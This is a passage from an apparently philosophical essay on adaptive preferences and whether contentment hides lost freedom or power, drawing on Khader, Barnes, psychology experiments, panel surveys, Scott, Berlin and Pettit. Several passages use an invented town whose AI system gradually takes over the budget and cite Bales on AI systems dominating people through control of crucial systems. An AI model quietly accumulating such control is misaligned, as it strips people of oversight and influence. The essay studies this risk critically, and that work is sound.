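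Khader's definition excludes the fox, as long as he has enough other food, because his basic flourishing does not depend on grapes. It also includes people whom Elster's account can leave out, because Elster describes someone who wants a thing, cannot get it and turns against it. A girl who grows up expecting to eat last may never have wanted an equal share, so she has no frustrated wish to suppress. Her preference can still be adaptive on Khader's definition.

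#### Why not call it a lack of autonomy?

Khader rejects the idea that adaptive preferences are failures of autonomy. Many people reflect on such preferences, endorse them and act on them with determination. The woman who eats last might defend her choice eloquently, and might pass Bruckner's test by endorsing it on reflection. If autonomy requires only such endorsement, many of the worrying cases don't count as adaptive. If it requires preferences to be free of social influence, hardly anyone is autonomous, including people who have adapted to privilege.

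Khader's other reason is practical. An aid worker who is told that a woman lacks autonomy may discount everything she says, including about her own needs. Saying that one of her preferences is bad for her implies nothing about her ability to make decisions. Khader assumes that people generally want to flourish, and that even people with some harmful preferences usually also want things that would make their lives better.

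A defender of autonomy could reply that this only shows how people might misuse the idea. Colburn, for example, objects to covert influence on a particular preference, which doesn't imply that the person is incompetent in general. Khader's stronger point is that a preference can be autonomous and still be a poor guide to what someone needs.

Khader's alternative relies on an account of flourishing, which she keeps deliberately vague and limits to basics because people from different cultures agree more about those. This works well for food, health and safety, but less clearly for power. People across the world will agree that a starving woman is not flourishing, but many fewer will agree that a healthy and prosperous person is failing to flourish because someone else makes the town's decisions. Unlike Nussbaum's list, Khader's definition therefore leaves open whether contentment with a loss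 of influence is an adaptive preference.

#### Mistaking a bad choice for a bad preference

Khader warns against several errors in identifying adaptive preferences. One is to attribute people's behavior to their psychology when the real cause is a lack of options. For example, a woman may hate her husband's violence and still have good reason not to report it if the police ignore such reports and she has nowhere else to live. An observer may wrongly conclude from her silence that she accepts the violence.

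Observers may also misread a trade-off. Suppose a mother arranges an early marriage for her daughter in a place where unmarried women can't hold land. She can choose marriage with security or school without it. Her choice shows how she ranks those two packages, but not that she values marriage above school. She might choose school if it also came with security. An observer who tries to correct her values has misunderstood her, because she needs different options.

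Uma Narayan's essay *Minds of Their Own* (2002) gives the real example of women in a Sufi community in Delhi who live in partial seclusion and wear the veil in public. Some of them told Narayan that the veil was hot and that seclusion limited their education and movements. They also valued the modesty and social standing that veiling gave them, and knew that refusing would have serious consequences for them. Narayan argues that these women bargain with a limited set of options, accepting some parts of the practice for the sake of others. In her view, they are neither simply forced to comply nor dupes who have absorbed the rules without question.

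Finally, outsiders may fail to recognise that somebody is flourishing in an unfamiliar way. A visitor who prizes independence might pity a woman who lives with three generations of her husband's family, while she herself values the company and the help with her children.

These warnings affect how to interpret contentment. The mother in the example may be thoroughly discontented with her options and still choose the marriage without hesitation. To find this out, someone has to ask her what she would choose if she had better options, and she has to trust that person enough to answer.

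### Disability, and whether there is a loss to adapt to

Elizabeth Barnes challenges the premise that the contented person has suffered a loss. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), she discusses disabled people who say that their lives are good and that they would not want to be rid of their disability. Many non-disabled people regard this preference as adaptation to a misfortune. Barnes replies that they are assuming that disability is a misfortune, so they can't use this view to show that disabled people are wrong about their own lives.

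Barnes compares disabled people with other minorities. Many gay people grew up in societies that made their lives harder and are nevertheless glad to be gay. One could say that they too have made peace with a condition they couldn't change, but most people now see that this would be an insult. Barnes thinks the adaptive-preference story about disability is no better unless it has some independent support. She develops her positive view in *The Minority Body* (2016), where she argues that physical disability is a way of being different that does not by itself make a person worse off. It may still make some things harder or impossible, and an unjust society may make it much worse.

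If people's satisfaction returns to its old level after they become disabled, satisfaction data alone can't show whether they adapted to a great loss or the loss was smaller than other people imagined.

Barnes's argument doesn't extend easily to the widows of Singur or the women without clean water. Malnutrition kills people, and we can establish that without asking whether they are content. Her point is that we need such independent evidence before we discount someone's contentment. A theory like Khader's is consistent with this, since it defines adaptive preferences partly by their harm to flourishing, but it then depends on a fair account of flourishing. Nussbaum's list, for instance, includes bodily health and the use of the senses, so one could read it as including the assumption that Barnes disputes.

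A contented person might likewise claim that a life without political influence is merely different, not worse. This is more plausible for someone who gives up a seat on a committee than for someone who can no longer resist decisions about their home or income. Influence protects the other things a person values, so losing it can harm them later even if nothing has gone wrong yet. This is a reason to think that a serious loss of power makes a person worse off, without inferring it from their supposed adaptation.

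### Whether adaptation matters in itself

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), Dale Dorsey rejects a different premise, that adaptive preferences deserve less weight than others. Most of the debate assumes this and tries to explain why. Dorsey argues that adaptive preferences are not a morally special category, and that whether a preference is adaptive does not settle how much it should count. On his view, when it seems wrong to go along with an adaptive preference, something else explains the problem, and a preference that is not adaptive can have the same problem.

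Two women might eat dangerously little for different reasons. One grew up in poverty and learned to want less, and the other grew up rich and wants to look like a model. Only the first has adapted to a lack of options, but both are in danger, so it would be odd to worry only about the first. Someone else might move away from the sea for a good job, stop missing the sea and take up gardening. This person has also adapted, but there seems to be no reason to discount their love of gardening.

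Khader could accept much of this, because her definition requires harm as well as adaptation. She might say that the category is still useful because improving bad conditions may change the harmful preferences they cause, though it would not help the woman who wants to look like a model. On that view, calling a preference "adaptive" identifies its cause, which helps in choosing a remedy, but does not imply that the cause makes the preference any worse.

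Dorsey's argument bears mostly on the moral question. Even if adaptation has no moral importance, people's tendency to want what they can get is still a reason not to infer from their satisfaction that they have good options.

### One preference, an earlier self and a later self

Sen, Nussbaum and Khader mostly write as if a harmful adaptive preference were simply bad for the person who has it. Rosa Terlazzo questions this in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), where "prudentially bad" means bad for the person concerned rather than morally bad or bad for others. She argues that the same preference can be bad for someone from the standpoint of their earlier self but good from that of their later self.

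Terlazzo's argument uses the idea of a transformative experience, one that changes what a person cares about so deeply that they can't fully assess it in advance. For example, parents take a curious girl of 12, who could have become an engineer, out of school to prepare her for marriage. At 40, she has built her life around her children, her religion and her standing among her neighbours, and she prefers this life to any other. A different upbringing would have been better for the girl, but the woman's life may now be better for her than engineering, because she has the skills, attachments and values that let her enjoy it. Terlazzo argues that both judgments can be correct on several of the main theories of well-being, so they don't depend on equating well-being with the satisfaction of desires.

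This explains why it can seem wrong to try to change the woman's preferences and equally wrong to cite her contentment as a reason to take other girls out of school. People who have already adapted may need a different policy from those who have not. Compensating the woman would also be hard, because free engineering classes at 40 would not give her what she lost as a girl.

Terlazzo's view has the uncomfortable implication that victims of a deep enough change may be better off keeping the preferences it gave them, and whoever caused the change could cite this in their defence. But this would not justify having taken better alternatives away from the victims' earlier selves. The view also implies that a population could be well served by its present arrangement of power and still have been wronged in the transition to it.

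### Who may discount a contented person's word?

Critics of these theories see a danger of paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good without their agreement. If a woman says she is content and an expert answers that her preferences are deformed, she has no obvious way to prove the expert wrong, because the more firmly she disagrees, the more thoroughly adapted she may seem. The danger grows when experts from richer countries doubt the contentment of poor women. In the debate about disability, Barnes similarly objects that it is unfair to readily believe disabled people when they say their lives are bad but look for a hidden explanation when they say their lives are good.

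If a government doubts a woman's statement that she is well fed, the justification it needs depends on how it responds. Offering to weigh her only requires a suspicion that self-reports can be wrong, and the Indian health surveys are enough evidence for that. Giving her a ration card she did not ask for requires a view about what everyone should have access to, but she doesn't have to use it. Forcing her to eat requires much more confidence that the government understands what is good for her better than she does, and a mistake would do far more damage.

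#### Offering options instead of imposing outcomes

Nussbaum relies on this difference in her main reply, which is that policy should aim at capability rather than functioning. People must be able to eat well, vote or work outside the home, but nobody has to do so. In *Women and Human Development*, she also replies that traditions which tell women what they may do are themselves paternalistic, and that any bill of rights interferes with groups that want to treat their members unequally.

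This reply succeeds against the objection that officials would force women into new lives. It doesn't remove the problem completely, and Nussbaum says only that her approach avoids paternalism "to some extent". Her list gives a central place to choice and to critical reflection on one's life, which many people don't practise and some don't value. New options can also have drawbacks. Once women are free to take paid work, a husband may demand that his wife take it, and she can no longer say that it is impossible.

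LibreTexts describes another difficulty that this reply creates. If a woman now has a capability but does not use it, the approach tells us to respect this as her own choice. But she may wrongly believe that the option is not really open to her, or that people like her should not take it. If we look only at capabilities, we could mistake adaptation for free choice.

Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain in one week of that year, suggests that the difficulty is real. Among 16-year-olds who had the capability to stay in full-time education, past deprivation and experience of inequality strongly influenced who stayed. Burchardt concludes that such a systematic pattern is unjust, even though each young person made a choice. Some may have made a reasonable trade-off, for instance because their families needed the wages, so the pattern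 doesn't show how many had adapted their preferences.

Letting people choose the capabilities themselves would make the list less paternalistic, but it reintroduces the problem of adaptive preferences. People may leave out what they have learned not to hope for, and their list would then reproduce their deprivation. Most versions of the capability approach can't fully avoid either this risk or the risk that a list drawn up by philosophers will ignore people's values.

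#### Asking before concluding

Khader's answer is for practitioners and the people concerned to judge together whether a preference is adaptive. A practitioner who suspects an adaptive preference should first find out through discussion how it affects the person's basic flourishing. If there are good grounds for the suspicion, the two then look for a strategy for change. The practitioner may have a view about what is good for people, but must be ready to learn that the supposed adaptive preference reflects a trade-off or an unfamiliar kind of good life. Ina Conradie worked in a similar way with women in a South African township, and Solava Ibrahim has proposed a model of development in which people reflect critically on their lives, form aspirations and plan how to achieve them.

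This is the most convincing of the replies because it lets contented people correct the person who doubts them. It also treats them as what Sen calls agents, people with their own goals who may knowingly put something else ahead of their well-being. He warns against seeing women only as patients who need help. But the discussion is not between equals if the practitioner controls the money. Participants may learn to express the aspirations that attract funding, and an observer could then mistake this new adaptation for a sign that they have overcome the old one.

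Discussion is also slow and only works on a small scale, so a national statistical office can't talk to everyone whose answers it doubts. It can check whether preferences and aspirations differ systematically by class, caste or gender, as Burchardt did, but LibreTexts notes that there may be no way to remove the effect of adaptation from the data afterwards. The office also shouldn't assume the effect is large. David Clark, who reviewed the research on development, found only limited support for the adaptation argument and thought the evidence was often hard to interpret.

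A government that finds a pattern like Burchardt's therefore can't tell which 16-year-olds would have stayed in school had they grown up in better circumstances. It can still pay poorer students a grant or make it easier to return to education at 25. Both measures leave the decision with the young people, and neither requires anyone to tell a contented school-leaver that they don't know their own mind.

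## How far people actually adapt to losing options

Satisfaction can hide a loss completely only if people's wants shrink about as much as their options do. Experiments can test whether people value something less once it is out of reach, and surveys that follow the same people for years can show whether their satisfaction recovers after a serious loss.

### Sour grapes in the laboratory

Pedersen's *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (2020) summarises six experiments in which Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent studied how 1,304 people in Norway and the United States responded to failure. In most of them, participants took a practice round of a cognitive test and received made-up feedback. According to Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, the researchers told half the participants that they were in the bottom 20% and the other half that they were in the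 top 20%. Participants then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how they would feel if they came in the top 10% on the real test.

People who got bad feedback on a practice round expected less happiness, pride and gratitude from a top score than the others did. But when everyone then got a top score, both groups were equally happy. Those who had failed the practice round also said the test had little to do with who they were or with their future, until they did well on it. The main exceptions were people with a strong drive to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them.

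The researchers think the others had cared about the test all along, which fits Breakey's suggestion that many people scorn what they can't have while still wanting it. But people who expected to fail were probably also surprised by their top score, and the surprise may have offset a real drop in how much they valued it. Either way, if asked before the real test, they would have understated how much a high score would mean to them.

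People may also warm to bad outcomes they expect. For *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) gave 288 people a questionnaire in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. It included one of five versions of an invented expert forecast, ranging from an eight-point win for Al Gore to an eight-point win for George W. Bush. When Gore seemed likely to win, Republicans rated a Gore presidency as more desirable and a Bush presidency as less desirable. Democrats also cooled on Gore when he seemed likely to lose, but the evidence that they warmed to Bush was weaker. People who supported neither party did not adjust their ratings.

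These shifts were small compared with the differences between the parties. The published test statistics imply that the forecast accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings of Bush and party allegiance for about 42%, each after setting aside the other effects in the analysis.

In another experiment, 203 Stanford students anonymously rated a possible change in their tuition fees. They read that the change had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of happening, and that it would be either very large or very small. The more likely a large change was, the more desirable students found it, even if it was an increase. Likelihood made no difference to their ratings of small changes. However, students always rated a decrease as more desirable than an increase.

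### Why finality matters

Other experiments have found that people want a thing more when they can't have it, which psychologists call reactance. In a 1966 experiment by Jack Brehm and colleagues, participants rated a record as much more desirable after learning they could not choose it as a gift. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suggested that people's response depends on whether a restriction is final. They noticed that participants in reactance experiments could usually get around the restriction, for instance by buying the record elsewhere.

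They first asked 76 students about lower speed limits in cities. All the students read that experts thought lower limits would improve safety. Some also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and the law would definitely come into effect. Others read that the law would come into effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who read only the expert opinion, frequent drivers liked the lower limits more if the law was certain (standardised coefficient 0.41, where 0 would mean no effect) and less if it still needed a vote (−0.40). Students who rarely drove showed neither effect.

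The second experiment, with 258 US residents, concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. People facing a ban that was certain said that using a phone in the car mattered less to them, while those facing an uncertain ban said it mattered more, even if the chance that officials would vote against the ban was "quite small". Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India. This makes it unlikely that participants simply took a law to be better because it was certain, since they could have drawn the same conclusion about India.

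A plausible reason why even a small chance might matter is that caring about a freedom motivates people to defend it while they might still keep it, but only frustrates them once it has definitely gone.

The tuition experiment does not fully fit this explanation. An increase with an 80% chance of happening is not final either, yet students warmed to it instead of resisting. Perhaps a higher price feels less like the loss of a freedom than a new rule does. The speed limit experiment was also small, with only about 25 people in each group. Finality probably matters, but it is unclear how certain a loss must be before people stop resisting it.

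Laurin later studied real changes. *Inaugurating Rationalization* reports that people rationalised three changes more in the days just after they took effect than in the days just before: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario, and Donald Trump's presidency in the United States. People already knew these changes were coming, so the change taking effect seems to have increased rationalisation in itself.

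Whether people accept a restriction may depend more on how permanent they think it is than on how permanent it is. Laurin and colleagues speculate that citizens rationalise the actions of a regime that seems permanent, and may turn against it once they see people topple similar regimes elsewhere. If so, this kind of contentment could disappear quickly. The researchers also doubt that people would rationalise every restriction, such as a government's sudden announcement that it would arrange all marriages.

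### Whether choosing changes what people want

People also lose options by choosing something else. Psychologists have studied this since 1956 with a design that Brehm introduced. Participants rank a set of objects, choose between two they ranked close together, then rank the whole set again. The chosen object usually moves up and the rejected one down. The standard explanation was that people feel uncomfortable about the good points of what they rejected, and change their preferences to relieve the discomfort.

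In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen point out that the rankings can move apart even if nobody's preferences change. They illustrate the problem with other researchers' experiment on children and monkeys. Suppose a child seems to like an apple, a banana and a cherry about equally. The child picks the apple over the banana, and then has to choose between the banana and the cherry. If choosing doesn't change preferences, you might expect half of all children to pick the banana.

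But the first choice reveals something about what the child already liked. There are six possible ways to rank three fruits, and picking the apple over the banana rules out three of them. The remaining rankings are:

- apple, banana, cherry
- apple, cherry, banana
- cherry, apple, banana

The cherry comes before the banana in two of the three orders, so only about a third of the children should pick the banana. In the experiment, 37% did. The original researchers compared this with 50% and concluded that rejecting something makes children like it less, but the correct comparison is with 33%, so the result is no evidence of any change.

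Brehm's design has the same problem because rankings are imprecise. Someone who ranks one picture 7th and another 9th, then chooses the 9th, may have preferred it all along. Their next ranking will tend to correct the first, making it look as though the choice changed their mind.

Chen and Risen tested this by asking 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice. Half of them chose between their 7th- and 9th-ranked prints before the second ranking, and half chose after it. Among those who chose before, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places in the second ranking. Among those who had not chosen yet, the prints they would later choose and reject still moved apart by 1.75 places. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

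*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* corrects part of this argument. Chen and Risen offered a mathematical proof that stable preferences always produce such a spread under certain conditions. The paper gives a counterexample in which stable preferences produce no spread, or even the reverse. It still agrees that Brehm's design is flawed.

Studies with better designs do find an effect. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoided the problem, with 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), which is conventionally considered between small and medium.

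One way to avoid the problem is to have people choose blindly, so that their existing preferences can't guide the choice. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, participants rated holiday destinations before and after such a choice, and their ratings still changed. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes an experiment in which people still gave higher ratings to the destinations they had chosen three years earlier, but not if a computer had told them what to choose.

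Choices about money may be different. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) had people choose between lotteries with real payouts. Participants first saw eight pairs of lotteries, each including a lottery A. For half the participants, the other lottery in each pair was plainly worse, so they chose A. For the other half, it was plainly better, so they rejected A. Everyone then chose between each of the eight A lotteries and a new lottery, B. If choosing something makes people like it more, those who had chosen A the first time should have picked it more often the second time. Among the 586 people in the analysis, they picked it an average of 6.05 times out of eight, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected it.

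This result is consistent with the 43 studies, because the first choices in the lottery experiment were easy. Participants gave up nothing worth having, so they had no discomfort to relieve. They could also see exactly how much each lottery might pay, whereas people's views about a holiday destination are often vague.

Choice-induced change may therefore do little to reconcile people to losing options when somebody else takes them away. It matters more when people give up options themselves. Residents who vote to hand their budget to an AI system may like the arrangement slightly more afterwards because they chose it, but an effect this small would rarely turn strong opposition into support.

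### Disability, unemployment and poverty

Panel surveys interview the same people every year, so researchers can compare a person's satisfaction before and after a loss. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) used British data to estimate that people who become disabled regain about 30% to 50% of the satisfaction they lose, depending on severity. The Incidental Economist's *Adaptation to disability* gives the figures as about 50% for moderate disability, which leaves people able to do most everyday activities, and about 30% for severe disability. For example, if satisfaction fell from 5 to 4 on a seven-point scale, it would recover to about 4.5 after a moderate disability and 4.3 after a severe one.

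These estimates depend on the statistical method. Other researchers found no adaptation in the same British data. Poole (2022) analysed more recent British data and also found that severity matters. It explained more of the change in well-being after the onset of a disability than anything else he examined. Short but severe disabilities lowered life satisfaction by about half a point out of seven in the first year.

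Poverty is the clearest case of people not adapting. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016) followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor, fell further the poorer they were, and showed little sign of recovering while they stayed poor. In an earlier version of the work, Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2013) found that people who had once been poor were less satisfied even after escaping poverty.

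Panel studies have likewise found that people adapt to ordinary changes in income but not to unemployment. The unemployment result may understate adaptation somewhat. Official statistics usually count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so studies that use this definition leave out people who have stopped wanting a job.

This is strong evidence against any general version of the masking claim. People who become poor have far fewer options than before, and if their wants had shrunk to match, their satisfaction should have recovered. The evidence is less of a problem for Sen's argument about lifelong deprivation, because someone poor since birth has no level of satisfaction from before poverty for a survey to use as a comparison.

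Experiments find that people warm to a speed limit within minutes, while surveys find that they don't get used to poverty in years. The findings differ partly because the experiments and surveys measure different things. A person can decide that a lost career was never very important and still be unhappy without it. Giving up a goal often helps, according to a review of 235 studies described in Nautilus' *The Surprising Benefits of Giving Up*, but it may not restore all the lost satisfaction. People in poverty are also reminded of what they lack every month when the rent is due, while a resident who loses their say over the town budget may go years without a reminder.

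If that is right, a loss of influence should be harder to detect from people's satisfaction than a loss of income or health. The panel studies don't test this directly, because none follows people who lost only influence.

### Changes in how people use the scale

Even when reported satisfaction recovers, people may not feel any better. Suppose a man rates his life 4 out of 10 in the year after an accident and 6 out of 10 three years later. He may feel better, or he may feel the same but rate his life higher because he now compares himself with other patients at his clinic instead of with his colleagues.

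Let $w_t$ be how the man feels about his life at time $t$, and let $f_t$ be the rule by which he turns that feeling into a number. The change in his answers is then

$$f_2(w_2)-f_1(w_1)=\big[f_2(w_2)-f_2(w_1)\big]+\big[f_2(w_1)-f_1(w_1)\big].$$

The first bracket measures the change in his feelings, and the second measures the change in how he uses the scale. If he would now rate how he felt just after the accident as a 6, the first bracket is zero and the whole improvement comes from the change in how he uses the scale.

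Researchers can ask people to rate their earlier state again, but people may misremember it. They can also give people the same short description of an imaginary person's life both times and ask them to rate it. If someone rates that life a 5 the first time and a 7 the second, they have probably started to give higher ratings in general. This works only if they interpret the description the same way both times.

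A change in what matters to someone is different from a change in how they use the rating scale. If the man was a keen footballer and now cares more about music, he may really be more satisfied with his life, which is the kind of change the masking claim describes. If he only uses the scale differently, his answers can still hide a loss from other people, but his wants have not adapted to it.

Lower standards would not explain the results on poverty. If poor people had come to expect less and so gave the same feelings higher scores, their reported satisfaction should have risen. It stayed low, so they may feel even worse than the surveys suggest.

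### Pretending to be content

People may also say they are content because telling the truth would be risky. The political scientist James Scott made this objection to theories that subordinate people come to accept their position. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he describes a rice-growing village in Malaysia where combine harvesters had taken away much of the poor villagers' paid work. The poor mostly deferred to the rich landowners in public. Among themselves they complained that the rich were stingy, and some stole rice or worked slowly.

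In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott calls what subordinate people say in front of the powerful the "public transcript" and what they say when the powerful can't hear them the "hidden transcript". An official who hears only the public transcript can easily mistake caution for consent, even though the people themselves know what they have lost.

Feigned contentment therefore supports only part of the masking claim. People still say they are content while they lose power, but their wants have not changed, and they may resist as soon as it is safe.

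Some adaptation is sincere. The students in the tuition experiment answered anonymously and had no obvious reason to pretend that they minded a large increase less. In a village or a workplace, however, people may not believe a promise of anonymity.

Researchers can get around this by asking questions that don't reveal any individual's answer. Suppose they give half the workers in a factory a list of four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same list plus "I would like the manager to have less power". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.6, about 50% of workers agree with the extra statement. If only 10% agree when a supervisor asks them directly, many of the others are probably hiding their views.

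This method can detect what people hide from others, but not self-deception. To detect that, researchers would also have to see what people do in private when they get the option back.

| | Tells the manager | Says in confidence | If the option returns unobserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretends to be content | "I'm happy" | "I'm not happy" | Takes it |
| Still wants the option but denies it to themselves | "I'm happy" | "I'm happy" | Probably takes it |
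| No longer wants the option | "I'm happy" | "I'm happy" | Ignores it, at least at first |

Real people will not always fit the table. Someone who feigns contentment may leave the option alone because they suspect a trap, and someone who has stopped wanting it may try it out of curiosity. Small acts of resistance, such as slow work, are also useful evidence because people who are really content have less reason to resist.

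### A loss with no clear moment

The restrictions in these experiments were easy to notice, because a government announced a speed limit or a ban took effect on a particular day. Suppose instead that the AI system in the invented town takes over one small part of the budget each year, starting with street lighting and then the parks. After 15 years it controls the whole budget, but residents never voted on whether it should.

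Laurin and colleagues found that people resist a restriction that might not happen and rationalise one that certainly will, but only if the restriction affects them. Students who rarely drove did neither, and in the experiment by Kay and colleagues, students did not rationalise small changes in tuition. Each year's change to the budget may likewise be too small to produce either reaction. The residents could then remain satisfied without having adapted, because nothing has made them think about the loss. This is less likely if they also lose their jobs or much of their income because of the system's decisions, since the panel studies suggest that people go on minding such losses for years.

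Residents might begin to adapt only when somebody adds up the 15 changes and tells them what they have lost. If they think it is too late to do anything, they may decide that the budget meetings were never worth their evenings, but they may value the meetings more if they believe a vote could still restore them. The town would therefore learn more about what residents want by telling them about the changes in the third year, while the system controls only a few small items, than by surveying them in the fifteenth.

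## The contented slave: freedom and power measured apart from wants

If satisfaction is a poor guide to power, one alternative is to ignore what people want and look at what they could do. Philosophers have argued for this mostly in debates about freedom, where the standard example is a slave who has come to want nothing that her master forbids.

### Berlin's argument

In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin defended "negative liberty", which people have when others do not interfere with them. He originally described it as the absence of obstacles to a person's desires. As Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, notes, critics of the lecture first raised the problem of the contented slave. Berlin later changed his definition to avoid it. The argument runs as follows:

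1. Suppose that people are free as long as nobody frustrates their desires.
2. People can end frustration either by getting what they want or by ceasing to want it.
3. A slave who stops wanting everything her master forbids would therefore become free.
4. But she is still a slave, and her master has given up nothing.
5. So freedom must depend on what a person could do, whether or not they want to do it.

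*The Meaning and Value of Freedom* gives a milder example of the second step. A would-be novelist struggling with his book can end his frustration by getting it published or by giving up his ambitions. He might feel equally free either way, so the feeling is poor evidence of what he is able to do.

Thomas Hobbes held a view close to the one Berlin rejects. According to *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* (Moen, 2023), Hobbes thought that locking a tennis court makes you unfree to play only if you have formed the will to play, so you could regain your freedom by deciding to play chess instead. Most later defenders of negative liberty disagree. *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom* (Carter and Kramer, 2008) calls the starkest version of these defenders' position the "pure negative" view, on which whether you want to do something is irrelevant to whether you are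 free to do it.

Some philosophers accept that the contented slave is free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) links this position to ascetics, Stoics and Buddhist sages, who try to free themselves by extinguishing their desires. Berlin compares this to curing the pain of a wounded leg by cutting off the leg. Another problem is that a master could brainwash the slave out of her desires, leaving her with as few frustrated desires as a Stoic who had trained herself for years. Someone could call only the Stoic free, but her freedom would then depend on how she lost her desires, not just on having lost them.

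Berlin's argument shows that freedom can't depend on whether people get what they want at the moment. One could still give more weight to options that people might have reason to want, since the argument doesn't show that all options matter equally.

### Winning the master's favour

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks Berlin should have gone further. Berlin compared freedom to the number of doors open to a person, and Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. If the slave flatters the doorkeeper into leaving every door open, nobody interferes with her, so she is free on Berlin's definition. Pettit finds this "liberation by ingratiation" as absurd as liberation by adaptation, because the doorkeeper keeps all his power in both cases. He concludes that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them in ways they don't control, which he calls freedom as non-domination.

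Interference is not domination when the person subject to it controls it. In an example of Pettit's that Moen discusses, a man gives someone the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If he asks for it back at once and she refuses, she is following his instructions, so she doesn't dominate him. The residents in history (c) of the town case are in a similar position, because they have delegated the budget but can take it back by a vote.

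Suppose instead that the town's AI system adopts whatever budget residents propose, but only because its operators currently like to keep residents happy. Residents can still choose any budget, so Berlin would find little to object to, but Pettit would think they had already lost their freedom. Bales argues more generally that AI systems in control of crucial military and economic systems could plausibly dominate people in this sense without ever exerting that control.

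Defenders of the pure negative view reply that they can explain what is wrong with ingratiation without Pettit's theory. In an example by Matthew Kramer, a bully called Barry lets Ernest eat an apple only after Ernest has grovelled. Grovelling does not give Ernest a new freedom, because he was free all along to grovel first and eat later. But of the four ways to combine grovelling or not with eating or not, Barry leaves him only three, since Ernest can't eat the apple without grovelling. Moen argues that having to curry favour therefore reduces a person's overall freedom, which depends on the combinations of actions open to them.

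This reply works less well for a master who is kind by nature and asks for nothing, because all four combinations are then available. Goldwater answers that even a kind master's slave suffers actual interference. Slavery restricts a slave who never tests its limits, just as a prison wall interferes with a prisoner who never touches it. This argument is convincing for slaves, because laws already stop them from leaving, but less convincing when applied to the operators of the town's system, who have not yet put up any barrier.

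Critics also object that non-domination is impossible to achieve. Some group could always gang up on you, so if freedom requires that nobody be able to interfere, nobody is free. Pettit replies that it is enough if nobody can interfere with impunity and people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Moen points out that this protection still depends on officials and social norms, both of which can change.

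*Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit faces a dilemma, and that one way out would be to concede that domination does not limit people's freedom if they consider it consistent with their own best interests. But a slave could then become free by coming to believe that slavery was good for her, which is the kind of result Berlin wanted to avoid.

### Shaping wants and the problem of real interests

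A master may find it easier to change what his slave wants than to guard against his escape. Steven Lukes calls shaping people's wants the third dimension of power, alongside winning open disputes and keeping issues off the agenda. He thinks it can be the most effective, because people who already want what suits the powerful raise no objections. Elster took up Lukes's question about this kind of power.

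But to show that this has happened, an observer has to claim that people's wants conflict with their real interests, and those people may deny it. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Lukes discusses Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago adopted air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary, where US Steel dominated the economy, did so only in 1962. People generally don't want to breathe poisonous air, so it is fairly safe to assume that Gary's delay was against its residents' interests. It is much harder to establish that contented residents have a real interest in deciding the town budget.

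Lukes suggests asking what people would choose if they were free of the power in question. But nobody has made that choice, so an observer has to guess, and Berlin warned that such guesses are dangerous. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he writes that someone who claims to know people's "real" selves is "in a position to ignore the actual wishes of men or societies". Such a person can then coerce others in the name of those others' own freedom.

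Measuring options largely avoids this problem. An observer can find out which budgets the residents could bring about without deciding which budget they should want, or whether they should care.

### Counting options

The simplest measure is the number of options a person has. In 1990, the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that three plausible conditions lead to it. Let $A$ and $B$ be finite option sets. Write $A \succeq B$ if $A$ offers at least as much freedom as $B$, $A \succ B$ if it offers more, and $A \sim B$ if they offer the same amount. The conditions are:

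- All sets with only one option offer the same freedom: $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone: $\{x,y\} \succ \{x\}$.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare.

It follows that

$$A \succeq B \quad \text{if and only if} \quad |A| \geq |B|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of options in $A$. To see why, compare $\{a,b\}$ with $\{c,d\}$. Since $\{a\} \sim \{c\}$, adding $b$ to both gives $\{a,b\} \sim \{c,b\}$. Since $\{b\} \sim \{d\}$, adding $c$ to both gives $\{c,b\} \sim \{c,d\}$. So $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$ offer the same freedom, and similar steps work for larger sets.

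The slave can't raise this count by adapting, but the count treats all options alike. Sen objected that, by this measure, a choice among three awful options offers as much freedom as a choice among three excellent ones. Pattanaik and Xu themselves had doubts about the condition on adding options, because it ignores how similar the options are. Suppose one person can travel only by train and another only in a red car. If both are then offered a blue car, each has two options. But the first person seems to have gained more, because a train differs more from a blue car than a red car does.

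One remedy is to take account of what people might reasonably want. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed this in 1982, and Pattanaik and Xu later developed the idea. The relevant preferences are those that a reasonable person in the same position could have, whatever this person actually prefers. For example, one could count only the options that at least one such preference ranks first. But adding an option that every reasonable person would like best would then, oddly, reduce the count to one.

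Adding up weights avoids that problem. Let

$$W(A)=\sum_{x\in A}w(x),$$

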